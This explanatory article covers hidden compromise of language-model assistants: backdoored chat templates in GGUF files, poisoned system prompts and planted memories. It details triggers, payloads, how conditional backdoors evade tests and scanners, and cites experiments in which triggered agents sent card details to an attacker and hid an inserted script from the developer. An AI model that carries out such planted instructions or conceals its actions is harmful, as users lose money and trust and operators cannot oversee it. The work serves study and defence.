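# Persistent, invisible compromise of language-model outputs and its effect on user trust

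## What it means for a compromise to be persistent and invisible

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude place such a model inside other software, which collects the user's messages, adds its own text and returns the result. Anyone who alters the model or the software around it can change the answers that users receive, and an unauthorised or undisclosed alteration is a compromise. Some compromises end with the conversation in which they began, but others last for months, through restarts and new conversations, and users have no ordinary way to notice them.

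In computer security, the problem belongs under integrity, the assurance that nobody has corrupted a system or its data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications, and applies the term to a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds), its training data, and the infrastructure that trains and runs it. The definition includes secret modifications by people authorised to make them, as when a firm instructs its own assistant to favour a business partner without telling the customers who follow its advice.

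### From the question to the answer

Suppose the owner of a small business asks an assistant which accounting package to buy. The company that runs the assistant, its operator, puts instructions before the question. These instructions are called the system prompt, and users normally never see them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of a line telling the model that it is a helpful and concise financial assistant. The operator could add a line favouring one vendor, and so could an employee or an intruder with access to the operator's configuration.

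Many assistants then attach further material, such as notes stored from earlier conversations (the assistant's memory) or web pages fetched for the question. Even a complete outsider can influence the assistant through this material because, as NIST explains, language models have no separate channels for data and instructions. A sentence on a vendor's web page arrives as text, just as a sentence from the operator does. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that overrides the instructions the model should follow. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the assistant, and indirect if it is in a document or page that the assistant later processes. An injected web page affects the conversations that fetch it, while injected text stored in memory can return in every later conversation. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) describes attacks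 in which stored messages replay across sessions, sometimes acting only after a delay or once a condition is met.

At this point the question is one item in a list of messages, each labeled as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. A small program called the chat template converts this list into the single string of text the model needs, with markers in the right places. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that these templates are full programs with conditions and loops, and that they run each time the model does. In GGUF, a popular file format for models that people run on their own machines, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. Developers usually publish their models uncompressed, and volunteers make the smaller GGUF versions that people download. Anyone who distributes a GGUF version can replace the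 template without changing the weights.

The finished text then enters the model, whose weights assign a probability to each possible next fragment. The developer sets the weights through training, so the developer, or an insider there, could train in a preference for one accounting package. Outsiders can attempt the same thing through data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data. Developers collect much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish. A distributor can also offer a model whose weights already contain the unwanted behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that an adversary could train a corrupted copy separately and replace the legitimate model with it.

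All of this happens on a server, which may belong to the developer, the operator, a cloud company or the user. Anyone who controls the server or breaks into it can run a different model from the advertised one, or edit the text going into or out of the model.

The business owner sees none of these stages, only a fluent paragraph containing a recommendation. The paragraph would look much the same whichever stage had produced the preference.

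Fogel and colleagues compare four routes to compromise, which differ in the access they require. Poisoning the training data requires a way into training, altering the system prompt requires control of the deployment, and direct prompt injection requires interacting with the running system. Altering a template requires only the ability to publish a file. Their comparison lists properties an attacker would want, and only altering a template, their own method, has all of them. The choice of properties may slightly favor that method, since it leaves out the need for somebody to download the file and run it. This route can't reach a person using a large company's hosted assistant unless the company itself deploys a file from an untrusted source.

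### Triggers, payloads and biases that need no trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until some condition is met. The condition is called the trigger, and the resulting behaviour is called the payload. For example, an assistant might compare accounting packages fairly unless a user mentions running a charity, in which case it steers them to one product. The mention of a charity is the trigger, and the steering is the payload.

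*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) examined 65 papers and found that triggers ranged from a fixed string of letters to a subject, a writing style or a grammatical construction. Payloads also vary. Some insert a particular word, while others give the whole answer a quality such as hostility towards a politician. Some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with training data, while others also use it for tampering with the training procedure, which Fendley and colleagues call "model poisoning". The distinction matters because victims of data poisoning train the model themselves on bad material, whereas victims of model poisoning receive a finished model from the attacker.

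One category in the review is the "identity trigger", named after the function that returns its input unchanged, because the attacker alters nothing in the user's question. The planted behaviour appears on ordinary inputs the attacker chose in advance, such as all questions about politics. This is close to always-on manipulation, in which a planted bias needs no trigger and can affect any relevant answer. The boundary between always-on manipulation and backdoors is not sharp, since a bias confined to accounting software is always on for people shopping for that software and effectively dormant for everyone else.

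### Pillar Security's claim

The strongest public statement about such compromises came from Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. On 9 July 2025 its researcher Ariel Fogel, later an author of the paper on templates, announced that attackers could hide instructions in the chat templates of GGUF files. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, called the result "a persistent compromise that affects every user interaction", described it as "completely invisible to users and security systems", and said it "fundamentally undermines user trust in AI-generated content". Fogel ends the announcement by noting that Pillar's platform finds and flags such files. This commercial interest is a reason to check the wording against what Pillar showed, though it does not make the demonstration wrong.

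The demonstration used Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The hidden instruction took effect when a user asked for HTML, the code of web pages. Requests for jokes or general information got normal answers, and Fogel listed this dormancy among the attack's strengths. The announcement therefore describes a compromise that affects every interaction, although its payload activates in only a few.

Both descriptions are accurate, of different things. Write T for the clean template, T′ for the altered one, m for a conversation, τ for the trigger and π for the hidden instruction. Fogel and colleagues define the altered template this way:

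- T′(m) = π placed in front of T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The altered program runs on every call because it has to check for the trigger. When the trigger is absent, its output matches the clean template's exactly. The weights are also unchanged, so the model assigns each possible answer the same probability as it would with the clean template. The compromise therefore affects "every user interaction" only in the sense that the altered code runs each time.

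Pillar's later account, *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026), is more careful. It describes a "persistent, conditional backdoor", says that normal input yields normal behaviour, and leaves open how many altered templates are in circulation. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* gives what seems the fair reading of the original announcement: it did not demonstrate a widespread exploit, but it did show how little most practitioners can see of the text their models receive.

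A template can also carry an unconditional instruction. In August 2026, Itach and Luz (2026) demonstrated in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* a change that added hidden text to every system message in all later conversations. NVIDIA patched the underlying flaw in its software on 25 August, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), and NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* found no reports of real attacks at the time of disclosure. Such a template changes the model's input on every call, but it may not change every answer. For example, a hidden line about accounting software will hardly affect the answer to a question about pasta.

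NIST describes the relation between compromise and trust in nearly the opposite way from Pillar. It warns that integrity violations let attackers "weaponize the trust" users already have, and an attack that exploits trust works best while that trust is intact.

### Four measures

A phrase like "persistent, invisible compromise" mixes together four separate properties: how long the alteration lasts, how many answers it changes, how much it changes them, and who could notice it.

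The two in the middle have a simple formal definition. Let x be a prompt drawn from real use, meaning the user's question together with the conversation so far. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the clean system gives answer y, and Q(y|x) the same probability for the altered system. Probabilities are necessary because most assistants choose their words partly at random, so one question can get different answers on different days. Let d(x) be the distance between P and Q on that prompt, and ε a small threshold. Then:

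- Reach = the share of prompts x for which d(x) > ε
- Effect size = the average of d(x) over those prompts

The distance between the clean and altered systems should measure something the user cares about. For the business owner, that is how often each system recommends a product, not how it words its replies. If the clean system recommends package A in 30 of 100 answers and the altered one recommends it in 45, the effect size is 15 percentage points. No single answer is suspicious, because the clean system would have recommended package A to many of the same people.

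Reach multiplied by effect size gives approximately the average shift across all use, so a small bias that appears often can move the average more than a large one that appears rarely. In a hypothetical example, a backdoor that is triggered by one prompt in 1,000 and shifts the answer by 90 points moves the average by 0.09 points. A bias of 15 points on the one prompt in 50 that concerns software purchases moves it by 0.3 points, more than three times as far. The average does not measure harm, however, because one false bank account number can cost a user more than many nudges towards mediocre software.

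Published attack results are easy to misread because they usually report the attack success rate, which Fendley and colleagues define as the average success over the test inputs selected for poisoning. In most attacks, these are the inputs that carry the trigger. When Fogel and colleagues report that factual accuracy fell from about 90% to 15% on triggered questions, the drop is close to a measure of effect size. Reach also depends on how often real users set off the trigger, which is partly the attacker's choice. A common phrase reaches more users but creates more chances of discovery.

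A compromise with low reach can still affect many users. If it changes one answer in 200, a person who asks 300 questions has a 78% chance of receiving at least one changed answer, assuming the questions are independent. Pillar's phrase would be easier to defend if it said that most users are eventually affected, at least for a trigger that people type often enough.

Fendley and colleagues measure persistence as the attack success rate that remains after a specified change to the model, such as additional training or a defence. The same compromise can therefore score high for one change and zero for another. A template backdoor survives reloads and restarts because it is part of the file, but it disappears when somebody installs a clean file. Backdoors in the weights can survive further training, including safety training, according to research that NIST cites. A persistent backdoor does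 not necessarily affect many outputs, and it may stay in a system for years without changing a single answer.

How visible a compromise is depends on who is looking. A user sees only a question and an answer. An operator sees the messages it sends, but not necessarily the text the template produces from them. An auditor with the file can open the template and read it, and Fogel wrote in 2026 that anyone who does so can identify the injected logic. Even the 2025 announcement recommended such inspection as the main defence. The compromise is therefore "completely invisible" to users and to the automated scanners of the time, but not to a person who reads the template. A preference trained into the weights is harder to detect, because nobody can find it just by reading billions of numbers.

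| Measure | Triggered backdoor | Always-on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Depends on where it sits; dormancy gives few occasions for discovery | Depends on where it sits; every relevant answer is a possible clue |
| Reach | The prompts that contain the trigger, often very few | Potentially every prompt on the affected subject |
| Effect size | Can be very large, such as a false answer in place of a true one | Can be large, but a small shift is easier to hide |
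| Visibility | Ordinary tests miss it unless they happen to contain the trigger | One answer looks normal; repeated tests on the right subject can show the shift |

Banerjee and Aarne consider consistent bias the easier of the two to detect, since an evaluator can ask about sensitive topics repeatedly until a pattern appears. Their example is political bias, for which developers and government bodies already have sets of test questions. The argument is weaker for a commercial preference, such as favoring one accounting package, because an evaluator would first have to think of asking about that type of product.

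## Altered chat templates and system prompts

Every request to a chat assistant includes text the user did not write. Part is the operator's system prompt, and part can come from the chat template. Anyone who controls either one can give the model instructions without changing its weights.

### How a template's text becomes an instruction

Suppose again that a business owner asks which accounting package to buy. The application sends a list with two entries, the operator's system prompt and the owner's question, to the inference engine, the software that loads and runs a model file. The engine gives this list to the template. For each entry in order, the template writes a marker for the role and copies the text, then it adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. The engine splits the resulting string into tokens, the fragments a model works with, and the model begins its answer.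 When the owner asks a follow-up question, the template processes the whole conversation again, so it can add something at every turn.

Developers train chat models on conversations that use these same markers, so the models learn to treat text in the system position as authoritative. A model cannot check who put the text there. The template normally copies the operator's words into that position, but an altered template can also add a sentence of its own, and the model receives both as instructions of the same rank. Fogel and colleagues placed their hidden text at the very start, before anything the operator had written.

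In *BadTemplate*, a second study of altered templates, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that their hidden instruction worked better in the system message than in the user's message. This is some evidence that the instruction's position itself makes a difference.

Many operators screen users' messages and fetched web pages for injected instructions, but these filters miss text from an altered chat template because the template adds it after the screening.

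### Eighteen models with one hidden instruction

Fogel and colleagues tested the conditional template, which adds its hidden text only when the user's latest message contains the trigger. They added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. They tested it on eighteen open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models came from seven families, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, and ranged from about 1 billion to 72 billion weights.

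The main experiment used 500 factual questions from SQuAD, a public collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, and asked for one-sentence answers. The trigger was an ordinary request about how to answer, which a user might add unprompted. The hidden text instructed the model to give wrong but plausible answers. Each model answered the questions with both the clean and the altered template, with and without the trigger in each case. This design separates the effect of the altered template from any effect of the trigger phrase alone.

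The average fall in accuracy, from about 90% to 15%, conceals large differences between models, as this selection from the results shows:

| Model | Accuracy, clean template, no trigger | Accuracy, altered template, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 90.4% | 17.2% |
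| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Average of all eighteen | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Some of the errors would fool almost anyone. Asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine, but his father wanted him to become a priest. Many readers would catch other errors from the same experiment, such as the answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

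Larger models generally followed the hidden instruction more faithfully. Fogel and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions more reliably are easier to exploit in this way, although they acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. The pattern in the table could also arise because a model has to know the correct answer to avoid it every time, and larger models know more. The small Qwen 3 model, which kept about two thirds of its answers correct, doesn't fit a simple relationship between size and compliance. All the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are limited evidence of how newer ones would respond.

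When the trigger was absent or the template clean, accuracy stayed close to its normal level. The average deviation was 1.7 percentage points, and the largest was 6.0, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Fogel and colleagues report each condition separately for three models, and in those models the trigger phrase accounts for nearly all of the deviation. On the main engine, adding the phrase under a clean template moved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.8 points, while changing the template without the phrase moved it by at most 0.2 points, or one answer in 500. The small effect of the template is expected, because without the trigger the model receives the same input from either template.

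In a second experiment, the hidden text instructed the models to include a link chosen by the attacker. The trigger was again an ordinary request, and the models never included the link without it. They included it in about 90% of triggered answers on average when it was to appear openly, 81% when it was to be placed in a part of the answer that a web page does not display, and 67% when it was to be encoded.

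The researchers also repeated the tests on four inference engines, using three of the eighteen models, and the results barely changed. The 8-billion-weight Llama model, for example, answered between 2% and 8% of the triggered factual questions correctly on every engine. All four engines run the template stored in the file before the model runs, so switching engines gives no protection.

### From wrong answers to wrong actions

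An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task. An altered template can change what an agent does, and the user may see only a report that the task is complete.

Fogel and colleagues ran two small demonstrations. In the first, an agent shopped at a mock online store. The wording of the payment page was the trigger, so the user did not need to type anything unusual. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the (fictitious) card details to a server standing in for the attacker's, then completed the purchase normally. In the second, a coding agent added a hidden script to a web application in each of five triggered trials and did not mention the script in its explanation to the developer. Neither agent misbehaved in the trials without a trigger. The demonstrations show that the attack can work in realistic software, but there were too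 few trials to estimate how often it would.

The researchers measured how often the attack succeeded with three models on two standard sets of simulated tasks. On AgentDojo, the altered template achieved the attacker's goal in 61% of triggered episodes with one of Mistral's models, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with a Qwen 3 model. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, the rates with the trigger were 83%, 34% and 16%, in the same order. GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool in 17% of episodes even with a clean template, so the altered template accounts for only about half of its 34%.

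According to the paper's abstract, the attack bypasses every defence the benchmarks offer. Defences that mark or fence off text from outside sources made almost no difference, because the hidden instruction was not in that text. "Bypasses" is slightly loose for one defence, which lowered the attack's success rate on the Mistral model from 83% to 36%. However, no operator would want to use that defence, because the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks under it.

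### What the condition buys the attacker

Without the condition, an altered template simply puts the hidden text π in front of every prompt:

- T′(m) = π placed in front of T(m), for every conversation m

When a hidden instruction doesn't require a trigger, its reach depends on how many questions it applies to. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 contains a given trigger and that half of all prompts are factual questions. An instruction to answer factual questions wrongly would affect at most 0.1% of prompts if it required the trigger, and about 50% if it didn't.

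An unconditional instruction would also make discovery almost certain. If a company tested a downloaded model on 500 ordinary factual questions, and the average accuracies that Fogel and colleagues measured held, a clean file would give about 448 correct answers. A file with the unconditional instruction would give about 74, and the company would delete it. With the conditional version, if each question has a 0.1% chance of containing the trigger, the probability that at least one of the 500 contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If one does, the company would see perhaps one more mistake than the 52 or so that the clean model makes.

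An attacker who wants a hidden instruction to affect every conversation therefore has to settle for a smaller effect, such as a mild preference for one accounting package. Even then, the instruction appears in every prompt, so an operator who logs the full prompts sent to the model could find it in any entry. A conditional instruction leaves traces only in conversations that contain its trigger.

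The attacker can also widen the reach of a conditional backdoor by choosing the trigger well. Fogel and colleagues recommend considering the choice from the attacker's perspective, where the best phrase is one that the intended victims use naturally and other people rarely do. Software developers and shoppers, for instance, tend to use different stock phrases. One template can contain several trigger-payload pairs, each for a different group.

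Wang and colleagues tested a template that falls between the conditional and unconditional designs. It adds the same hidden text to every system message, an instruction to give a particular answer if the trigger appears. The model therefore has to check for the trigger itself, and it sometimes makes mistakes that a program comparing strings would not.

In the experiments, nine models sorted short texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, or spam and legitimate phone messages. The hidden text named a category to choose whenever the trigger appeared. Some test texts belonged in the attacker's category anyway, so even a clean model shows an attack success rate of about 50% with two categories and about 17% with six. With a one-word trigger, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights reached 99.6% on film reviews, which had two categories. On product reviews, which had six, it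 reached only 36%, and Mistral-Small stayed at 17%, which means the attack had no visible effect there.

Text that is always present can also disturb answers it was not meant to change. On inputs without the trigger, accuracy usually moved by less than four percentage points, but Mistral-Small's accuracy at classifying spam fell from 77% to 52%, about the level of random guessing. Any company testing a spam filter would notice that drop. Fogel and colleagues' template can't cause this side effect because it adds nothing when the trigger is absent.

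### One altered system prompt, many users

People who use a large company's hosted assistant are mostly safe from altered model files, but not from an altered system prompt. The operator's application stores the prompt once and sends it with every request, so a single edit affects everyone who uses the application afterwards. An outsider can also supply harmful text without breaking in. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2026) points out that operators increasingly deploy system prompts downloaded from public marketplaces, and describes a conditional form of poisoning that uses this route.

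Guo and Cai (2025) argue in *System Prompt Poisoning* that security research had focused on threats from users' messages and from model outputs. A user who injects an instruction into their own conversation usually affects only that conversation, whereas an instruction in the system prompt affects people who did nothing unusual and have no connection with the attacker.

Guo and Cai report that the attack works on tasks in mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and language processing. They call it persistent. An instruction in the system prompt can persist through a long conversation because the application sends the prompt again with each turn, in the same privileged position.

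Fogel and colleagues say that one advantage of altered templates over altered system prompts is that they survive a reload of the model. Whether this is right depends on where the operator keeps the prompt. Text that an intruder inserts into a running program disappears when the program restarts. But if the intruder has edited the stored copy, every restart loads the altered version until somebody at the company corrects it.

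The results in *BadTemplate* indicate how faithfully hosted models follow such text. Wang and colleagues could not replace the templates of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which they used as closed services, so they put their hidden instruction directly in the system prompt. These trials therefore effectively tested system prompt poisoning. The attack succeeded at least 91% of the time on every task, including the product reviews on which several open models had resisted it. On film reviews, all three models gave the attacker's answer every time the trigger appeared. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hosted models resisted less because they are better at following instructions, which agrees with what Fogel and colleagues found. But sorting texts into categories is a much narrower task than giving advice, and a model that follows a rule about labels may not follow one about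 medicine or money.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps before answering, often improves results in mathematics, but it did not protect the models in Guo and Cai's tests. The model writes those steps while reading the same altered prompt, so the added text can influence each step as well as the final answer. Asking for more steps gives the model no information about which instructions are genuine. A reminder to ignore suspicious instructions would not solve this problem either, because it is also just text that the model has to weigh against an instruction that appears to come from the operator.

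The agent experiments of Fogel and colleagues show this process in more detail because they used a Qwen 3 model, which writes out its reasoning before it acts. In every AgentDojo episode where the attack succeeded, the model mentioned the hidden instruction in its reasoning and gave it priority. The attack's success rate was only 19%, but caution does not seem to explain this, since the model rarely refused explicitly. In about 46% of the failed attempts, the model reasoned only about the user's task, and in another 28% it ran out of space before it could act. Fogel and colleagues conclude that the low rate was an accident of how this model reasons and that a better-prepared payload would probably raise it.

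Written reasoning may still help reveal an attack. In each of those successful attacks, an operator who kept and read the reasoning would have found the hidden instruction in plain words. Operators can also compare their system prompts with an approved copy. Users can make these checks only if the operator shows them the text.

### Laboratory results and actual use

In all the experiments described so far, researchers played both attacker and victim under controlled conditions. The experiments don't measure how often people alter templates in practice, which depends partly on how many templates exist.

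According to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, held over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. These files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates. A small team could read all of the templates, though checking every file by hand would be impractical.

Splunk, which makes software for searching large volumes of technical records, conducted the most extensive search for malicious templates so far. In January 2026 it collected metadata from about 156,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face, downloading only the first part of each file, which contains the template. It removed duplicates and what it calls structural noise, leaving about 1,200 distinct records, then narrowed these to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting. It found no malicious templates and described template tampering as a "plausible but currently unexploited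 risk".

Splunk also looked for files whose built-in template differed from the one on the repository's public page, because an attacker would need such a hidden difference. It found some, but they had innocent explanations, such as somebody adapting the file to another program. Legitimate operators also change templates, sometimes for safety. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that label users' messages as untrusted. Combined with a safety-minded system prompt, these templates raised seven models' refusal rate for harmful requests by an average of 12.5 percentage points. A difference from the original is therefore a reason to read the template, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

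The survey's main weakness is its last step, which reduced 1,200 records to about 50 templates. Fogel reported around 2,600 distinct templates on the same site in the same month. Splunk explains the reduction only as "aggregation and comparison". If it merged nearly identical templates, it could have grouped one containing a backdoor of fewer than ten lines with harmless ones. The survey's result is good evidence that crude tampering was not widespread on Hugging Face in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about a single careful attack, and no evidence about files that people exchange elsewhere.

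Automated checks would probably not have revealed such an attack. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, and the site's scanners raised no warning. Those scanners check for malicious software and unsafe data storage, but an altered template contains only ordinary text and conditions. Wang and colleagues report that Hugging Face's checks missed their altered templates too, and that a language model asked to judge the templates recognised only a small fraction of them. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models at home, promised a fix when the researchers informed them. The absence of warnings is therefore very weak evidence of how many altered templates exist. Splunk's search is better evidence, despite its gaps, because people there read the templates they had singled out.

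At least one public case outside the laboratory involved a system prompt. In 2025, xAI attributed strange political statements by its chatbot Grok to an unauthorised change to its prompt. Nobody can survey system prompts the way Splunk surveyed templates, because most operators keep them private. Cases become known when users complain about odd answers or the operator discloses what happened, so a small, steady bias would be the least likely to be counted.

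## Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Unlike an altered template or system prompt, text planted in an assistant's memory usually affects only one person, because the memory belongs to one account. But it can influence every later conversation on that account where it seems relevant. Security researchers call planting such text memory poisoning, and even an outsider can do it.

### How a line enters memory and comes back

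A language model's weights do not change when somebody talks to it, so an assistant needs extra software to remember its users. During or after a conversation, the software or the model writes notes about the user. The software stores these notes with the user's account and adds some of them to the prompt in later conversations.

According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from past chats, and the 2026 version builds on that process.

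Users write little of what ChatGPT remembers about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 95% of 7,051 memory updates.

Some assistants add every stored note to the prompt, while others search for notes close in meaning to the question. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, which gives a planted note the same position as the operator's instructions. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Hermes was much more vulnerable, partly because of how it loads memory and partly because it had looser rules about what to store.

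Suppose the business owner asks an assistant to summarise an article about bookkeeping, and the page contains hidden text claiming that the reader prefers a certain vendor's software. The assistant stores this as a fact about the owner. Weeks later, the owner asks which accounting package to buy, and the assistant retrieves the note because it is relevant. Using it would be good service if the preference were genuine. The article is no longer in the conversation, so the owner sees nothing that links the recommendation to it.

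In 2024, soon after the memory feature appeared, the security researcher Johann Rehberger publicly demonstrated that he could make ChatGPT store false memories from material he controlled.

### Businesses that plant recommendations

By early 2026 ordinary companies were trying the same thing as a form of marketing. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, published that February, Microsoft reported on 60 days of AI-related links that its security researchers had seen in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant promotional memories. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". (An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* wrongly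 gives the number of companies as over 50.)

The companies typically used a button for summarising a web page with AI. The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the text includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future. The most aggressive examples added whole passages of advertising copy. A visitor can see the full text by hovering over the link, but somebody who only wants a summary has little reason to look. Hiding the instruction may bring the buttons under rules on undisclosed advertising.

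Microsoft traced the trend to free, ready-made tools that their makers promote as search marketing for language models. A website owner can add the buttons by installing a plugin.

The study counted attempts, and Microsoft did not report how often they succeeded, saying only that effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. It also did not measure how long planted memories lasted or whether they changed any user's decisions. The report's story about a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider after clicking such a button is hypothetical. Microsoft concludes that the technique is "already widespread", but it does not say how many links it examined or how many people clicked them. The findings are good evidence that many companies were willing to try this, but they do not show how many accounts contain a planted memory.

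Microsoft's screenshots do show one success, on a site invented for the purpose. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reports that, after the click, the assistant's saved memories listed the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice.

### How often the planting works

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each stage of an attack on six models. The attacker controlled only a document that the user gave the assistant, such as a news article or a legal filing. A planted memory changes a later answer only if all three stages succeed:

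- P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

The researchers compared a simple attack, which placed the false memory inside an invented user review, with wording that another language model had improved over many rounds. They then started new conversations without the document. These are the results for memories meant to change the assistant's advice or manner, in the setting where the model writes its own memories:

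| Model | Written, simple text | Written, optimised text | Used in related conversations, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 85% |

When the new conversation was about the same subject as the planted memory, the assistants retrieved it 90% to 95% of the time. Over all three stages, the optimised attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of unrelated ones. Selective retrieval does not protect assistants that insert every memory into every prompt, but even with the planted memory in the prompt, the six models acted on it in no more than 6% of unrelated conversations.

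A planted memory therefore works much like a constant bias limited to one subject. If one in 50 of the business owner's conversations concerns software purchases, and the assistant behaves as GPT-5.5 did, a memory already in place would affect only about 1% of all the owner's conversations (0.02 × 0.92 × 0.54), but about half of those about software purchases.

Wording made a very large difference on the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The promotional prompts that Microsoft found were blunt, like the simple attack, which usually failed on those models. However, neither column gives the success rate of the buttons, because a button places its text in the user's own message, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues hid their instructions in a document. An assistant has more reason to obey what looks like a direct request from its user.

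The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three live services. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. The researchers had selected these attacks from ones that had already worked in the laboratory, so the figures confirm that the problem exists in real products but overstate how often a new attack would succeed.

These tests used fresh memories, but whether a planted memory still affects advice weeks later depends on what happens as the assistant accumulates other material. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoryDojo*, using an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. They planted a text once, usually in the first session, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging. When the text was optimised and all the tasks came from a single field, the agent carried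 out the attacker's aim in 9% to 46% of later tasks.

The effect was weaker when tasks from different fields alternated, and weaker still when the agent's memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. With those conversations in memory, the attacker's aim appeared in 0% to 5% of later tasks. In a memory system called Letta, they reduced the rate from about 15% to zero. In another, Memora, at least one later task was affected in 45% of the runs, although only 5% of later tasks were affected overall.

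The effect also faded over time in four of the systems, in sequences of up to 60 sessions without the earlier conversations. With Letta, it was about as strong after more than 30 sessions as in the first ten, apparently because Letta keeps a core set of notes permanently in the prompt. So whether a planted instruction still biases advice weeks later depends heavily on how the memory is designed and what else it contains.

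Older experiments suggest the same. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* summarises a 2025 attack called MINJA, which used only ordinary queries. On GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model, it planted its entries more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim more than 70% of the time. TechRadar adds that later researchers considered the test conditions idealised. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a Llama model that already had correct examples in memory still stored about 99% of the planted entries. But it almost never gave the attacker's answer when it retrieved only three memories per question. The attack became more effective as that number rose towards ten.

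Someone who has often discussed accounting with an assistant is therefore probably less vulnerable to a planted accounting tip than someone who has never discussed it.

### Reading and deleting stored memories

Microsoft describes the manipulation as "invisible and persistent", but in the same report it explains where Copilot users can read and delete their saved memories. Both points are reasonable, because the biased answer looks normal while its cause may be written in plain language on a settings page. Memory poisoning is unusual in that the people it affects can see it if they check their saved memories.

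Reading the list need not take long, since Dash's sample works out at about 26 memories per person. Recognising a planted memory is harder. Microsoft advises people to remove entries they don't remember creating, but the system creates about 96% of memories unasked, so that description fits nearly the whole list. Dash also found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had told the assistant, which leaves about four in a list of 26 that were not. An odd entry is therefore weak evidence of tampering. A more useful warning sign is an entry that favours a named company, website or product that the user doesn't remember preferring.

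OpenAI's recent changes to ChatGPT make it easier to see which memories influenced an answer but harder to see everything that is stored. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a feature called Sources, which can list, next to an answer, the memories, past chats or files that contributed to it. OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor. The newer memory system replaces the complete list of memories with a summary that can omit details, so a user who finds nothing suspicious in the summary cannot conclude that nothing suspicious is stored. Some accounts can switch back to the older list.

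Deletion can also be incomplete. OpenAI keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, and deleting a chat does not necessarily remove a memory made from it. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the memory, the chat where the information first appeared, and any copies in files or connected apps. If the user deletes only the memory, the original request stays in the chat history, and ChatGPT can create new memories from it.

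An agent can also copy a planted instruction within its own memory. When it acts on the instruction, it may record what it did as a new memory, or rewrite a harmless one to include the instruction. Using optimised text, Yang and colleagues found such secondary entries in 37% to 63% of later sessions that retrieved planted material, depending on the memory system. In those sessions, deleting the original entry would have left another one in place.

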